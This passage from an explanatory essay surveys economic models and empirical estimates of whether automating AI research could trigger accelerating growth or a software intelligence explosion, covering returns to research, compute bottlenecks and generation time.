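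The strength of the loop plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for it:

(people's yearly improvement at tasks + automation rate / (1−σ)) / GDP growth

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year and GDP grows by 3 percent, the loop's strength in the first scenario is very close to 1. Raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.8 percent, or σ from 0.3 to 0.33, would push it over that threshold. Past data are far too imprecise to distinguish between such close values, and the 0.5 percent is an assumption, so the model cannot show whether growth would eventually explode on past trends. It better supports the claim that any acceleration would be slow, because a loop with a strength near 1 builds up slowly on either side of the threshold.

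### Where the two forecasts part

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if automation is fast enough. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. The two teams disagree about how soon machines will take over nearly everything, and how much an economy gains before then.

The first disagreement is about σ. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, a small amount of automation can be enough because the weights stay fixed as AI gets cheaper, which amounts to setting σ at 1. With σ at 0.3, the remaining human tasks would take up a growing share of spending, and the loop would weaken unless automation kept advancing. Jones has since become more pessimistic about σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that his newer draft uses 0.2. That value also fits a calculation from his published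 essay, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In that calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, now taken to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 percent. With σ at 0.5, GDP would double.

A blogger at Bayesian Investor replies that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects robots to match typical human workers by around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The logic is sound, although energy, land or raw materials could then become the weak links. The timing is much less certain, because it depends on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.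 Their data, however, end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture much of the effect of recent AI.

The models also differ in where automation can happen first. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines cannot take over research any sooner than they take over work such as childcare and construction. Davidson and colleagues let AI take over software research completely while people still do 95 percent of the work elsewhere. This difference explains much of why Davidson and colleagues get a singularity in six years, while Jones and Tonetti find that infinite software would add 2 percent to GDP. The 2 percent counts only what software contributes to output today, not any research that better AI software might do.

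## Whether AI could accelerate its own software research

AI may take over software research before most other work, because it is done on computers and AI companies know it firsthand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. If better software makes AI a better researcher, and AI then writes still better software, AI progress could speed up long before AI has transformed the rest of the economy.

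### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson modelled this loop together with several others in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, an AI system's abilities depend on the effective compute that went into training it:

effective compute = spending on chips × computing power per dollar × software efficiency

Software that needs half as much computing for the same result raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including tasks in chip and software research. Chips and software then start to improve faster, and spending also starts to grow faster because output is higher.

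In Davidson's model, chips and software each follow the ideas production function. He based his r of about 5 for chips on the record of Moore's Law, and used an r of about 1.25 for software. He also included weak links, so the tasks that people still do slow research.

Davidson then asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than a year. The answer depends heavily on how much effective compute the second kind of AI requires compared with the first. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he had little evidence for it.

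More spending and better chips drive much of the acceleration in this model. However, chip factories take years to build, while a company can use new software almost immediately. Later work has therefore focused on a software intelligence explosion, in which software alone sustains the acceleration.

### Why r has to exceed 1

Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of its software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort L is then proportional to A, and the ideas production function becomes:

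dA/dt = c A^λ A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A = c A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

Small differences in r have large effects over time. The table shows two cases with λ = 1 in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

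| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 29 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | just under 3 years | 12 years |

In the first case, efficiency reaches infinity after a little less than four years. If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take six months, so ten doublings would take five years.

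Even with r below 1, progress could jump when AI first takes over the research, because AI researchers would greatly outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The jump happens once, and r then determines whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

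### Estimates for software

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson collect evidence on the pace of software improvement. From 2012 to 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running language models has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running. OpenAI's staff has doubled about every ten months, so dividing ten by six would give an r of about 1.7.

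Other estimates use records from particular kinds of software. Some of the earliest, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024, cover older programs such as chess engines. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added language models in a 2025 essay, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

| Software | r | Range |
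|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | |

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the three estimates with their ranges. The other two estimates come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which also gives an earlier figure of about 1.4 for image recognition. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing power for experiments.

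Davidson and Thomas Houlden used such estimates to make a forecast in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also from 2025. Their simulations varied r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, as well as the size of the initial jump and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a 60 percent probability that fully automating AI research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent probability that it would compress ten years into one. Forethought gives only about a 50 percent chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself. The 60 and 50 percent figures are compatible because a large initial jump could produce three years of progress in one without further acceleration.

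How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ and β individually as well as on their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. With λ = 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

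### Researchers or chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Each year, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold while the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold. Because the two rose together, the historical record does not show how much AI progress came from more researchers and how much from more experiments.

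The difference matters because a software intelligence explosion adds researchers without adding chips. Suppose that

research effort = L^a E^(1−a)

where E is computing power for experiments. If L and E grew at the same rate, an estimate that credits all progress to researchers is too high, and the r for researchers alone is a times as large. With a at one half, 1.4 becomes 0.7. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If companies divide their budgets well, a would be about a third too, and the measured r would have to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate.

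Better software could remove this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used data from four AI companies to test how far researchers and computing can replace each other. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means extra researchers can easily make up for scarce chips. When they counted only the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of such experiments.

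Which version is right depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If small experiments are informative, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, companies use up the efficiency gains by training more capable models and can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in that case. They also note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and might learn to do so more reliably. Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to settle the question with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

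Some past software gains also depended on having more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 that did not depend on scale. If that pattern held, software progress would slow sharply once the number of chips stopped growing. But companies expected to have more chips, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, and they might look for different ones if their stock were fixed.

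### How close the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop while AI still does only part of the research. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

r × research gain per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

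They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The third number is 6.5, which means that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress not to slow, each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last.

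The estimate of the actual gain compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit at the start of the period, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point, compounded, which leaves the loop short of the threshold.

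Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come with the last 8 points, the gain would be 19 percent a point. The threshold is uncertain too, because Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models would lower it to about 8 percent. The calculation makes it unlikely that AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration in this period, but it is little help in predicting how soon that could happen.

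Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to calculate the gain from research budgets. It equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by about 0.15 to 0.3. For a gain of 15 percent, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. Companies do not publish this share. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This is only a partial clue, because the share also depends on salaries and on OpenAI's much larger spending on experiments.

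### More AI researchers or better ones

The derivation of r above 1 assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do limit research, as weak links limit the whole economy. If AI only becomes more capable, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with the same total amount of AI work. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each:

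efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he sets at 0.61. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, so the efficiency return is 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that measure the length of tasks AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the distribution of lengths among METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He credits 46 percent of the growth in task length to software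 and the rest to computing, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty, with estimates ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over that bottleneck.

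Data from AI companies are most informative about capability. In *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, and staff may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Anthropic's measure is closer to what Tadepalli needs because it weights types of research work by the staff time they take. By that measure, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

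Both records suggest slower progress than Tadepalli assumes. At OpenAI, the share of tasks that agents failed to complete fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, a continuous rate of about 0.6 a year. At Anthropic, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell at about 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 2.5. Using the lower rates in his formula reduces the capability return from 3.45 to between 0.8 and 1, which would make capability at least as much of a bottleneck as efficiency. However, the periods are short, and working without close supervision is a higher standard than being able to do a task, so these rates may understate the growth of capability.

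### The time around the loop

The equations so far treat progress as continuous. In practice, AI researchers have to design and train a better system before it can contribute to the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether AI progress can become infinite at a finite date.

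If each round of improvement takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however large the gains become. An infinite result in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, and they must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

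In the earlier example with β = 0.8, the sixth doubling of efficiency takes three months, about as long as a large training run can take today. To stay on the predicted path after that, companies would have to shorten their training runs or gain more than one doubling from each. More efficient training would help with both, and companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord doubts that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle at a much higher steady rate and eventually level off.

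Ord's argument rules out infinite progress with a fixed generation time, but not acceleration, since each round can still bring a larger percentage gain than the last. It also limits what a measurement like that of Cunningham and colleagues can show, because the loop's strength may later rise above or fall below the threshold. Progress could also cause trouble without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress.
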